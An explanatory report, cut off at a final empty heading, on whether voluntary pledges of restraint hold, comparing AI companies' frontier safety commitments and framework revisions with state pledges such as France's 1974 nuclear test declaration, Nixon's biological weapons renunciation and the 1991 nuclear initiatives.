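# Do informal statements of restraint by states and AI labs actually hold?

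## What is an informal statement of restraint, and when does it count as kept?

An informal statement of restraint is a public promise by a state or a company not to do something dangerous, with no treaty, contract or statute behind it. Governments made such promises about nuclear tests and biological weapons during the Cold War. AI companies have made them since 2023, mostly about what they will do if a new model turns out to be dangerous.

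On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its nuclear tests underground once it had finished that summer's open-air series in the South Pacific. Over the next four months the president and several ministers repeated this, mostly in firmer terms (International Court of Justice, 1974). The French government recognised no legal duty to stop open-air testing. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, also promised restraint, saying it would pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety procedures fell behind them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

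Much of the restraint on developers of the most capable AI models now comes from promises of this kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which grades AI companies on safety, described their published rules as more complete than before but with "weak teeth". Legislators deciding how quickly to act have to estimate how far they can rely on such promises, and they can consult the record of similar promises that states have made for decades.

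### When a public statement binds a state

A pledge is a public statement by a state or company that it will refrain from something, without a treaty, contract or statute to enforce it. A moratorium is a pledge to stop an activity for a stated or indefinite period. In a treaty or contract, another party has agreed to the terms and can insist on them. With a statute, a legislature writes the rule and a government punishes offenders. But the state or company that makes a pledge usually writes, interprets and revises it alone.

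The line is less clear for states because of the French nuclear tests. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. France replied that the court had no jurisdiction and did not take part. According to the court's overview of *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the judges ordered France in June 1973 to avoid any test that dropped fall-out on the two countries while the cases were pending. France still went ahead with its 1974 test series.

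The case then depended on what French officials had said in public. A French embassy note of 10 June 1974 described the coming tests as the last of their type "in the normal course of events", and New Zealand's lawyers treated that phrase as an escape clause. In October France's defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed when someone pointed out that the qualifying phrase was missing. New Zealand's prime minister still thought France had left itself the option of more tests.

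The judges held that France had made a binding promise, although New Zealand's prime minister had not believed so. A state that publicly makes a declaration, intending to be bound by it, is legally required to act consistently with it. The declaration may be spoken or written, and other states need not accept it, offer anything in return or even reply. The judges cautioned that such statements should be read narrowly because they limit a state's freedom. But they took the French statements together and found an undertaking to the whole world, which France could not drop through "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". They therefore held, by nine votes to six, that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object.

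The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body that works on codifying international law, turned this reasoning into ten guiding principles. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by declaration. Other officials can do so only within their own field and with authority. The terms must be clear and specific, and any unclear terms are read narrowly. Many statements fail this test. When the permanent members of the Security Council made declarations on nuclear weapons in April 1995, states without such weapons doubted that the declarations were binding, and the Commission remarked that the wording supported their doubts.

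The Commission also said that a state may withdraw or amend a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

A declaration like France's is still a pledge, because a legal duty may not be enforced. In 1974 the judges declined to consider what would happen if France broke its word, except to note that New Zealand could ask them to look at the case again. The principles cover only states, so this body of law gives no legal force to a company's public promise, however solemn.

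### The working terms of a pledge

Two pledges with similar wording can commit their makers to very different things. To compare them, we need to know what each maker gives up, what triggers the duty, what exceptions apply, who can change the text, who checks compliance, and what happens if the maker breaks the pledge.

A good example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, and four more did so later. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not published the safety rules they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In its strongest sentence,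 the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below certain thresholds.

The companies appear to give up a lot, because the sentence covers building a model as well as releasing it. But it applies only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Nobody defined "develop", so a company could dispute whether an unfinished training run counts.

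The condition that triggers the commitment is much less firm, because each company sets its own thresholds, "with input from trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". The same company then assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the mitigations are good enough. It must explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of intolerable risk, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a company can still set its thresholds so high that its models never cross them.

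The Seoul sentence is stricter about exceptions than some companies' own rules because it has no competitor clause, a term that lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. The second version of Anthropic's policy had such a clause, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

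The remaining terms leave nearly everything to the companies. Their approaches to the commitments "may evolve", provided they update the public and give reasons. They must be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part. There is no penalty for a breach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, reached the same conclusion about AI companies' voluntary commitments in general. It found that if a company's internal safety governance fails, "no external mechanism picks up the slack".

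So a company could follow the Seoul commitment to the letter for years without ever giving up a model. Whether it would give one up when it mattered depends largely on the thresholds, which are in a different document.

### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

That document is a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules for testing frontier models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and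 eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve allowed the company to change the policy.

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or development until it does. Holden Karnofsky set out this general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He had helped develop the idea in 2023, and later, while working at Anthropic, he argued for loosening the company's version.

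In Karnofsky's worked example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer may offer a model with this ability only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it without restrictions. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development as soon as warning signs appear, and a promise to do so is a pause commitment.

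Conditional commitments are attractive because people can sign the same text even if they disagree about when the tripwire will be reached, or whether it ever will be. The safeguards start only when that happens, so signers who expect it next year also expect safeguards then, while those who think it will never come have agreed to little more than running tests.

Judging whether such a commitment was kept then requires knowing when its "if" has come true. Developers can't give novices the model and watch whether they build a weapon, so they mostly use quick question-and-answer tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported being in this "zone of ambiguity" on biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low,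 but it had no strong argument that the risk was high either. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases. A less cautious developer could have concluded from the same results that the safeguards weren't required, and an outsider would have had trouble proving it wrong.

### Six outcomes

Suppose a company pledges not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and says outside testers will decide whether a model can do this. That pledge can have six outcomes.

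| Outcome | Meaning | What the invented company does |
|---|---|---|
| Kept under pressure | The maker gives up something it wants in order to honour the pledge | The testers get the recipe out of a new model. The company holds it back for five months while a rival takes its customers. |
| Untested | The pledge has not yet required its maker to give up anything it wanted | None of the company's models is any good at chemistry, and it releases them all. |
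| Openly revised | The maker changes the pledge and tells those who rely on it | The company announces that its own staff will do the testing from now on, and explains why. |
| Quietly revised | The maker changes the pledge without telling those who rely on it, or discloses the change only in a footnote, changelog or deleted page | The same change turns up in a replacement file under the old title. |
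| Lapsed | The pledge runs out, and nobody has revised or broken it | The pledge was for two years. The two years end and the company does not renew it. |
| Breached | The maker acts against the pledge while it is still in force | The testers get the recipe. The company releases the model anyway, with the pledge still on its website. |

One pledge can receive several of these verdicts over time. It may go untested for years and then change in the month when keeping it would have required a sacrifice, so each verdict needs a date. Only a pledge that its maker kept under pressure counts as fully kept.

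An untested pledge is weak evidence because sincere and insincere makers behave alike while honouring it is free. Take an observer who gives even odds that a company means what it says. Suppose that a sincere company always keeps its word, while an insincere one keeps it whenever that costs nothing but only one time in five when it hurts. After ten years in which the pledge cost nothing, the observer has learned nothing and should still say 50%. After a single costly occasion on which the company kept its word, the odds are five to one in favour of sincerity, or about 83%. (The numbers are made up, but the gap between the two cases does not depend on them much.)

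The French promise was legally binding, but keeping it would be weak evidence of what France would do if restraint meant giving up the weapons programme itself. France's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September 1974 that French nuclear technology had reached a stage where the programme could continue with underground tests. By that account, France was giving up atmospheric testing, which it no longer needed.

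A pledge can also look untested because its maker has avoided the test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that one of Anthropic's own arguments for rewriting its policy was that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold reached if doing so would require expensive safeguards or a pause.

People disagree most about whether a commitment still counts as kept when it is openly revised. When Anthropic replaced its pause commitment, Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and in the discussion beneath it. The policy had always allowed for revision, and Karnofsky thought anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. A critic in the same discussion replied that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had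 broken a promise that people relied on, but still gave it credit for announcing the change: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later."

The International Law Commission's considerations on withdrawal do not legally bind a company, but they are useful here. They include whether the text allowed for revision, whether others had relied on it, and whether circumstances had really changed. A right to revise in the original text favors the company, but it does not settle the matter if the company's staff were telling people something firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reported hearing from Anthropic employees on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Karnofsky replied to complaints of this sort that few people had given specifics about who promised what, or who had made important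 plans because of it.

Open revision differs from breach mainly in that the people who relied on the promise learn that they should stop relying on it, and can object, resign, switch supplier or call for a law. Anthropic, for example, lists the versions of its policy by date and publishes redlines (marked-up comparisons with the earlier text) for updates such as versions 3.1 to 3.3, so readers can see which words were removed and when. Such notice is far more useful a year before the old rule would have applied than the day before, when people have little time to respond. To judge how useful the notice was, a reader therefore needs the date of the first act that the old text would have forbidden.

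## Why would anyone keep a promise that no court enforces?

Publishing a pledge takes almost no money or effort. If breaking it also has no consequences, game theorists call it cheap talk. Companies that intend to keep their word and companies that don't will publish the same text, because both want the goodwill it brings, so readers can't use the text to tell them apart.

A promise that no one can enforce can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can shout which side they will take and believe each other, since neither wants a crash. Pledges of restraint are harder to believe, because the maker may gain a great deal by breaking them while everyone else relaxes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the extreme case of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to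 threaten their survival. It treats diplomatic assurances as weak evidence, though worth something if officials keep stressing the same goals over a long period. A promise usually persuades a sceptic only if its maker would lose something by breaking it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act that makes a promise believable because it would be too burdensome for an insincere party. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) described two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classified signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether keeping the promise changes the cost. That gives four combinations, so Quek added installment costs and reducible costs. Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about threats to fight, and Patell and Guest apply the same four kinds to promises not to fight.

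A state or company ties its hands by making a promise that it will face a penalty for breaking. A president who publicly promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, and then attacks one, may face angry voters and allies. Political scientists call this penalty audience costs. Similarly, a chief executive might tell staff and customers that the company will hold back any model that fails an outside test. If the company releases such a model anyway, engineers may resign and customers may leave.

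The evidence on audience costs is mixed. Quek cites Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States came out ahead. Shareholders, likewise, may be pleased when a company drops a promise that was costing them money.

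With sunk costs, the sender spends money upfront that it cannot recover, whatever it does next. The usual state example is mobilising troops, although this is rarely a pure case, since mobilised troops also improve the odds of winning. A company could make a large grant to an independent laboratory that tests AI models, on terms that prevent it from recovering the money whether or not it acts on the results.

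Installment costs are future payments that the sender will owe whether or not it keeps its promise. The United States has kept nuclear weapons in several allied countries since the Cold War, partly to show that it would defend them, and Quek estimates that one such base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave a company example in 2023. Anthropic had held back its Claude model until another company released a similarly capable product, and it could never recover what it lost by waiting.

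The sender also pays reducible costs up front, but it recovers some or all of them by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now and loses fewer people if it goes to war as threatened. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy moved military families out of the US base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced American losses in a war. To signal restraint, a state could place assets in escrow with a neutral third party and forfeit them if it attacked. A company could deposit a large sum on similar terms and get it back once outside testers had confirmed that it kept its pledge.

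In December 2017 Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each read about an imaginary country that had threatened another with war over territory and backed the threat with a signal that cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
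| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal made the threat no more believable than a free one did. The exception was reducible costs. Quek suggests that a small gesture may reveal that the sender isn't willing to make a bigger one. Installment costs did worst, as even the high-cost version didn't beat the free one by a statistically significant margin. The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats between invented countries, so the results are only suggestive for promises of restraint. The four kinds are also hard to compare with one another, because the free signals scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45, although they differed only in wording.

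Theory also gives reason to doubt that spending money up front can prove restraint. In Patell and Guest's model, a state is about to gain a decisive advantage over a rival, and the rival must decide whether to start a war before that happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing extra to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 in an early war. The restrained state would pay up to 20 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive state would pay up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and get the chance to dominate later. Any fee high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

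Tying hands and escrow can work better because they penalize a state only if it breaks its word. If attacking would lose the state at least 100, even an aggressive state does better by keeping its promise. Its rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state it faces.

### Removing the option to break the promise

A promiser could also make its promise impossible to break. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Their main example is a state that builds only AI systems that lack the abilities it would need to dominate others, or that would refuse their operators' requests to use those abilities. A more speculative example is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. On a small scale, a company that deletes every copy of a dangerous model can no longer release it, although it could train another.

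The difficulties are severe. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would have to check the systems it knows about and confirm that there are no secret ones. AI systems that never design a weapon could still make scientific discoveries that people turn into weapons. Because AI systems help build their successors, the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest warn that a mechanism for locking in such behaviour would itself be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct mistakes in a system's goals.

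States may not want such guarantees. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a country could make its threats believable by leaving itself no choice but to carry them out, and many scholars came to think that states often do this. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands this way because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. His evidence comes mostly from Cold War crises. If promises of restraint follow the same pattern, we should expect states and labs to leave themselves a way out, such as the competitor clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy.

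### When retaliation makes restraint pay

Two rivals can sometimes rely on each other's restraint without any signal, because each would retaliate if the other cheated. A repeated game shows when this works. In each round, both sides choose whether to refrain. If both do, each gets R. A side that cheats gets a larger payoff, T, for the k rounds it takes the other side to find out. Both sides then stop refraining for good, and each gets P, which is less than R. Each side values a payoff one round from now at d times the same payoff today, where d is between 0 and 1.

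A side that keeps its word forever receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A side that cheats receives T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Its total is [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as cheating when

R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k,

which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derived an equivalent condition for states that can cheat at any moment. Restraint is easier to sustain when states care more about the future, catch cheating sooner, gain less from cheating and lose more when cooperation ends.

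Let R be 3, P be 1 and d be 0.9. If cheating yields 5 per round, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh power 0.48, restraint holds if each side can detect cheating within six rounds. An honest side earns 30 in total, while a cheat earns 28.7 if it goes undetected for six rounds and 30.9 if it goes undetected for seven. If cheating yields 10 per round, the right-hand side rises to 7/9, or 0.78, and each side must detect cheating within two rounds. If cheating yields more than 21 per round, restraint fails even when cheating is detected after one round.

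This model assumes the two sides have already agreed on what to refrain from, but Fearon points out that they must first bargain over the terms. Caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers. Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce, since the side with the worse deal is more tempted to cheat.

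The model also assumes that both sides agree on what counts as cheating and never accuse each other by mistake. Many pledges are too vague for both sides to agree on what would break them. The Seoul commitments, for example, never define "develop". A single mistaken accusation could also end restraint for good.

And the model is about mutual restraint between two parties, while a pledge often comes from one party among many. A rival that never promised anything has no restraint to withdraw, so it can't punish a company for breaking its word. If the rival gains enough ground while the company keeps its pledge, it may give the company a reason to break it.

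### When the prize grows or the promiser changes

In the repeated game, payoffs stay the same from round to round, but in practice the reward for breaking a promise can outgrow the penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger. A country that dominates all others also needs their good opinion and future cooperation less. Audience costs abroad therefore shrink just as the temptation to cheat (T in the game) peaks, and the collapse of restraint no longer hurts the country that broke its promise.

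Companies face a milder version of this. A young AI company with few customers gives up little by promising to delay a dangerous model. A few years later, the same delay might lose it billions in revenue and its place among the leaders, while the penalty for breaking the promise is still some bad press and a few resignations.

An escrow deposit could in principle grow along with the prize. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, while the host kept the power to seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, which would avoid the question of when to return the deposit. But politicians might never agree to put enough at stake, and a sufficiently powerful state might take the chips back by force. It would then have to attack its victim and the host at the same time, because the host could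 destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack.

The promiser can change, not just the prize for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A government may be sincere today, but elections bring in new leaders, and leaders' aims may change as great power comes within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. Let V be what its rival would lose by being at its mercy, and c what the rival would lose in an early war. If the rival waits, it expects to lose p × V, so it waits only if p is at most c/V. If it would lose 20 in an early war and 100 at its opponent's mercy, it can tolerate a 20% chance that its opponent will change. If it would lose 1,000 at its opponent's mercy, it can tolerate only a 2% chance.

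A company can change in the same way when it gets a new chief executive, takes on new investors or lists its shares on a stock market. The people who wrote the pledge may have been sincere, but they may no longer be in charge when keeping it goes against the company's interests. Patell and Guest think a state can ease such doubts a little by appointing officials with a record of restraint and by repeating its assurances over the years.

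They are more hopeful about less extreme cases. Rivals may doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States would abuse one. A promise then only has to make them a little less afraid, so that war no longer looks worth fighting. The promise may not have to last forever either, if the rivals expect to catch up.

### Promising what one would have done anyway

Even a long record of kept promises may reveal little, because parties choose what to promise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states comply with treaties because most treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply even though hardly anyone enforces treaties. Those scholars blamed most failures on vague wording,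 governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments couldn't control. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the finding about compliance but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters.

Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a neighbouring district that cut nothing, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

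How hard a treaty is to keep depends on what Downs and colleagues call its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each set tariffs of 100% if left alone. Each country needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper promises need stronger enforcement, so states without it make shallow ones. Fearon's model supports this conclusion, since states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to collapse.

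The arms-control record offers some support. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its signatories broke it often. Japan did so systematically, often in secret, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. In environmental policy, most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

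The objection that states and labs promise only what they would have done anyway applies even more strongly to pledges, because no other party can insist on harder terms. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 may be an example, if the armed forces had little use for the weapons they gave up.

The managerial school argued that retaliation takes considerable resources, can hurt parties who kept their word, and may wreck cooperation on other matters. It also argued that openness can deter cheating without retaliation, because a state that expects others to discover a violation expects to gain less from it. Downs and colleagues replied that discovery matters mostly because of how others react to it, and that this reaction is a form of enforcement.

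Some deep agreements have also held without provisions for enforcement. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and the strategic arms reduction talks led to a cut of about 40% in the warheads covered by the agreement. Downs and colleagues conceded that such agreements exist but questioned how deep these two were, because their depth was measured against the behaviour of a Soviet government that soon ceased to exist.

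They also admitted that their argument loses its force if states face few problems in which each side gains by cheating. This concession matters for dangerous technology. If two countries each want a weapon only because they fear that the other will build it, a promise not to build it can remove the fear and prevent an arms race, even though neither gives up anything by making it. The promise is shallow in that each country would have done the same if it had felt safe, but it may be the reason they feel safe.

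Another reply is that compliance is the wrong thing to measure. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) separates whether parties obey a rule from whether the rule changes anything. If a company promises to hold back a risky model for six months but releases it after four, it has broken its word but may still have given everyone else four months to prepare. A company can also keep its word perfectly and change nothing, if all it promised was never to sell a model that nobody wants.

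Which promises get made also depends on what the maker wanted at the time. A pledge that required no sacrifice then may first be tested five years later, when keeping it would mean giving up something valuable. By then, staff, customers or other governments may have come to rely on it.

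## What happened when states gave up weapons by announcement?

A state that promises only what it would have done anyway can still get rid of real weapons. The United States destroyed its biological weapons after a presidential announcement, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began taking thousands of nuclear weapons out of service, also by announcement. American pledges on landmines have been far less stable. In 2026 a Russian offer to keep the limits of an expiring nuclear treaty never became an agreement.

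### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. The country would confine its biological research to defence and dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return.

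Before the president renounced biological weapons, his advisers had concluded that they were of little use. Bidgood and Revill (2026) reconstruct the decision in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The president's scientific advisers reported that biological weapons acted slowly, performed unreliably in the field, had unpredictable effects and kept badly in storage. A week before the announcement, the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". It wanted to keep chemical weapons because it thought they were a more useful deterrent, and the United States also had a large nuclear arsenal.

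Renouncing biological weapons also had political benefits. Other governments were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a policy review. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes how Nixon tried to publicise the decision as much as possible. Nixon had Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tell White House staff that the previous president could not have achieved it.

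Trials on land and at sea had convinced the US army that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. But the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little need for a second way to kill millions of people and good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap one.

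The government then gave public evidence that it was keeping its word. In July 1971 it began destroying its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, and converting the facilities to other uses. The press reported widely on the work. The government also published annual reports on its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site, and he accepted. Bidgood and Revill call this "demonstrative verification", which means offering evidence of compliance that no agreement requires.

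In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had broken Nixon's ban by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax as well as smallpox and botulism germs. Wampler describes the stock as enough to sicken or kill millions of people. Nobody watching the public destruction of the main stocks could have known about it. Nixon's order also allowed work on offensive uses where defensive research required it, and outsiders would have struggled to tell such work from a weapons programme.

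The main American promise counts as untested because keeping it required no serious sacrifice. The CIA's stock, however, was a breach. Ending the programme was still a real change.

### Whether Moscow believed it

Soviet officials could see much of what the United States was doing, but this probably did not convince the Soviet military that it had given up biological weapons. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute that studies the United States, later told Western researchers that the military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. Wampler lists several reasons for suspicion, including a 1964 statement by the retired head of the American programme that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The later discovery of the CIA's stock gave suspicious officials better evidence.

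Soviet diplomats responded more favourably. The Soviet government had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American negotiators saw signs that it might accept a separate biological ban, and in March 1971 it proposed one. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1971, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Bidgood and Revill credit Nixon's announcement with helping to build momentum for the treaty, though they note that nothing in 1969 indicated that one would follow. Both governments also cared more about their nuclear arms talks, which a quick agreement on biological weapons might help.

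The convention was legally binding, but the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of laboratories and factories that hid much of its weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. After the Cold War, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept its offensive programme going throughout, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

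The CIA's stock became public only in 1975, after the Soviet programme had begun, so it can't explain why the programme started. It may have helped Soviet officials justify continuing. The convention had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme, and in July 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add monitoring.

So the United States largely kept a promise that had no legal force, while the Soviet Union broke a legally binding treaty. This comparison shows that a legal duty without inspection could not restrain a government that still wanted the weapons. It doesn't show that treaties are useless, because the two governments differed in many ways.

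### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left President George H.W. Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried especially about tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons that armies and navies carry for use in battle.

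In a televised address on 27 September, Bush announced a series of cuts and invited the Soviet Union to make similar ones. He intended to go ahead whether or not it did. Gorbachev replied eight days later with his own list of cuts.

| Weapons | What Bush announced | What Gorbachev announced |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and nuclear mines; withdraw air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
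| Tactical weapons at sea | Withdraw them from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Withdraw them from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy some and store the rest |
| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due for elimination under the START treaty off alert | Take 503 off alert |
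| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a new short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin announced his own the next day. Together these announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest cut ever made in nuclear arsenals.

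The number of weapons destroyed is less certain. Both governments had promised to scrap only some of their naval weapons and store the rest, which they could later put back on ships. Russia has said it reduced its tactical arsenal to about a quarter of its 1991 size but has never published the 1991 figure. The initiatives included no inspections or data exchanges that would have let Washington check.

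The main advantage of announcing cuts was speed. The two governments had needed more than a decade to negotiate START, which they signed in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, so a treaty on tactical weapons would almost certainly have come too late for Gorbachev to sign. Yeltsin took over the Soviet commitments and added to them, although a change of leadership can weaken a promise.

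The cuts were also fairly easy for both sides to make. Bidgood and Revill write that the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled weapons "a terrible program". Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was less enthusiastic, because he and his staff thought tactical weapons abroad helped reassure allies. In Moscow, many senior officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the savings may have helped persuade them. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, or $263 million at the time, while the economy was in crisis.

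The United States kept its main commitments, but they came under little pressure until recently. Bush said American ships would not carry tactical nuclear weapons "under normal circumstances", an escape clause similar to the one in France's 1974 statement on nuclear tests. Congress has since ordered the development of a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Deploying it would reverse part of what Bush announced, unless a future president argued that circumstances were no longer normal.

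The dispute over whether Russia kept its pledge began in earnest in 2004, when a senior American official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were goodwill gestures and that it was wrong to speak of obligations. American officials have repeated the charge since. If they are right, Russia breached its pledge, because it never announced that it was withdrawing from it. But nobody outside the Russian government can settle the question, because the pledge gave other countries no right to inspect Russia's storage sites.

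### What UNIDIR learned from three cases

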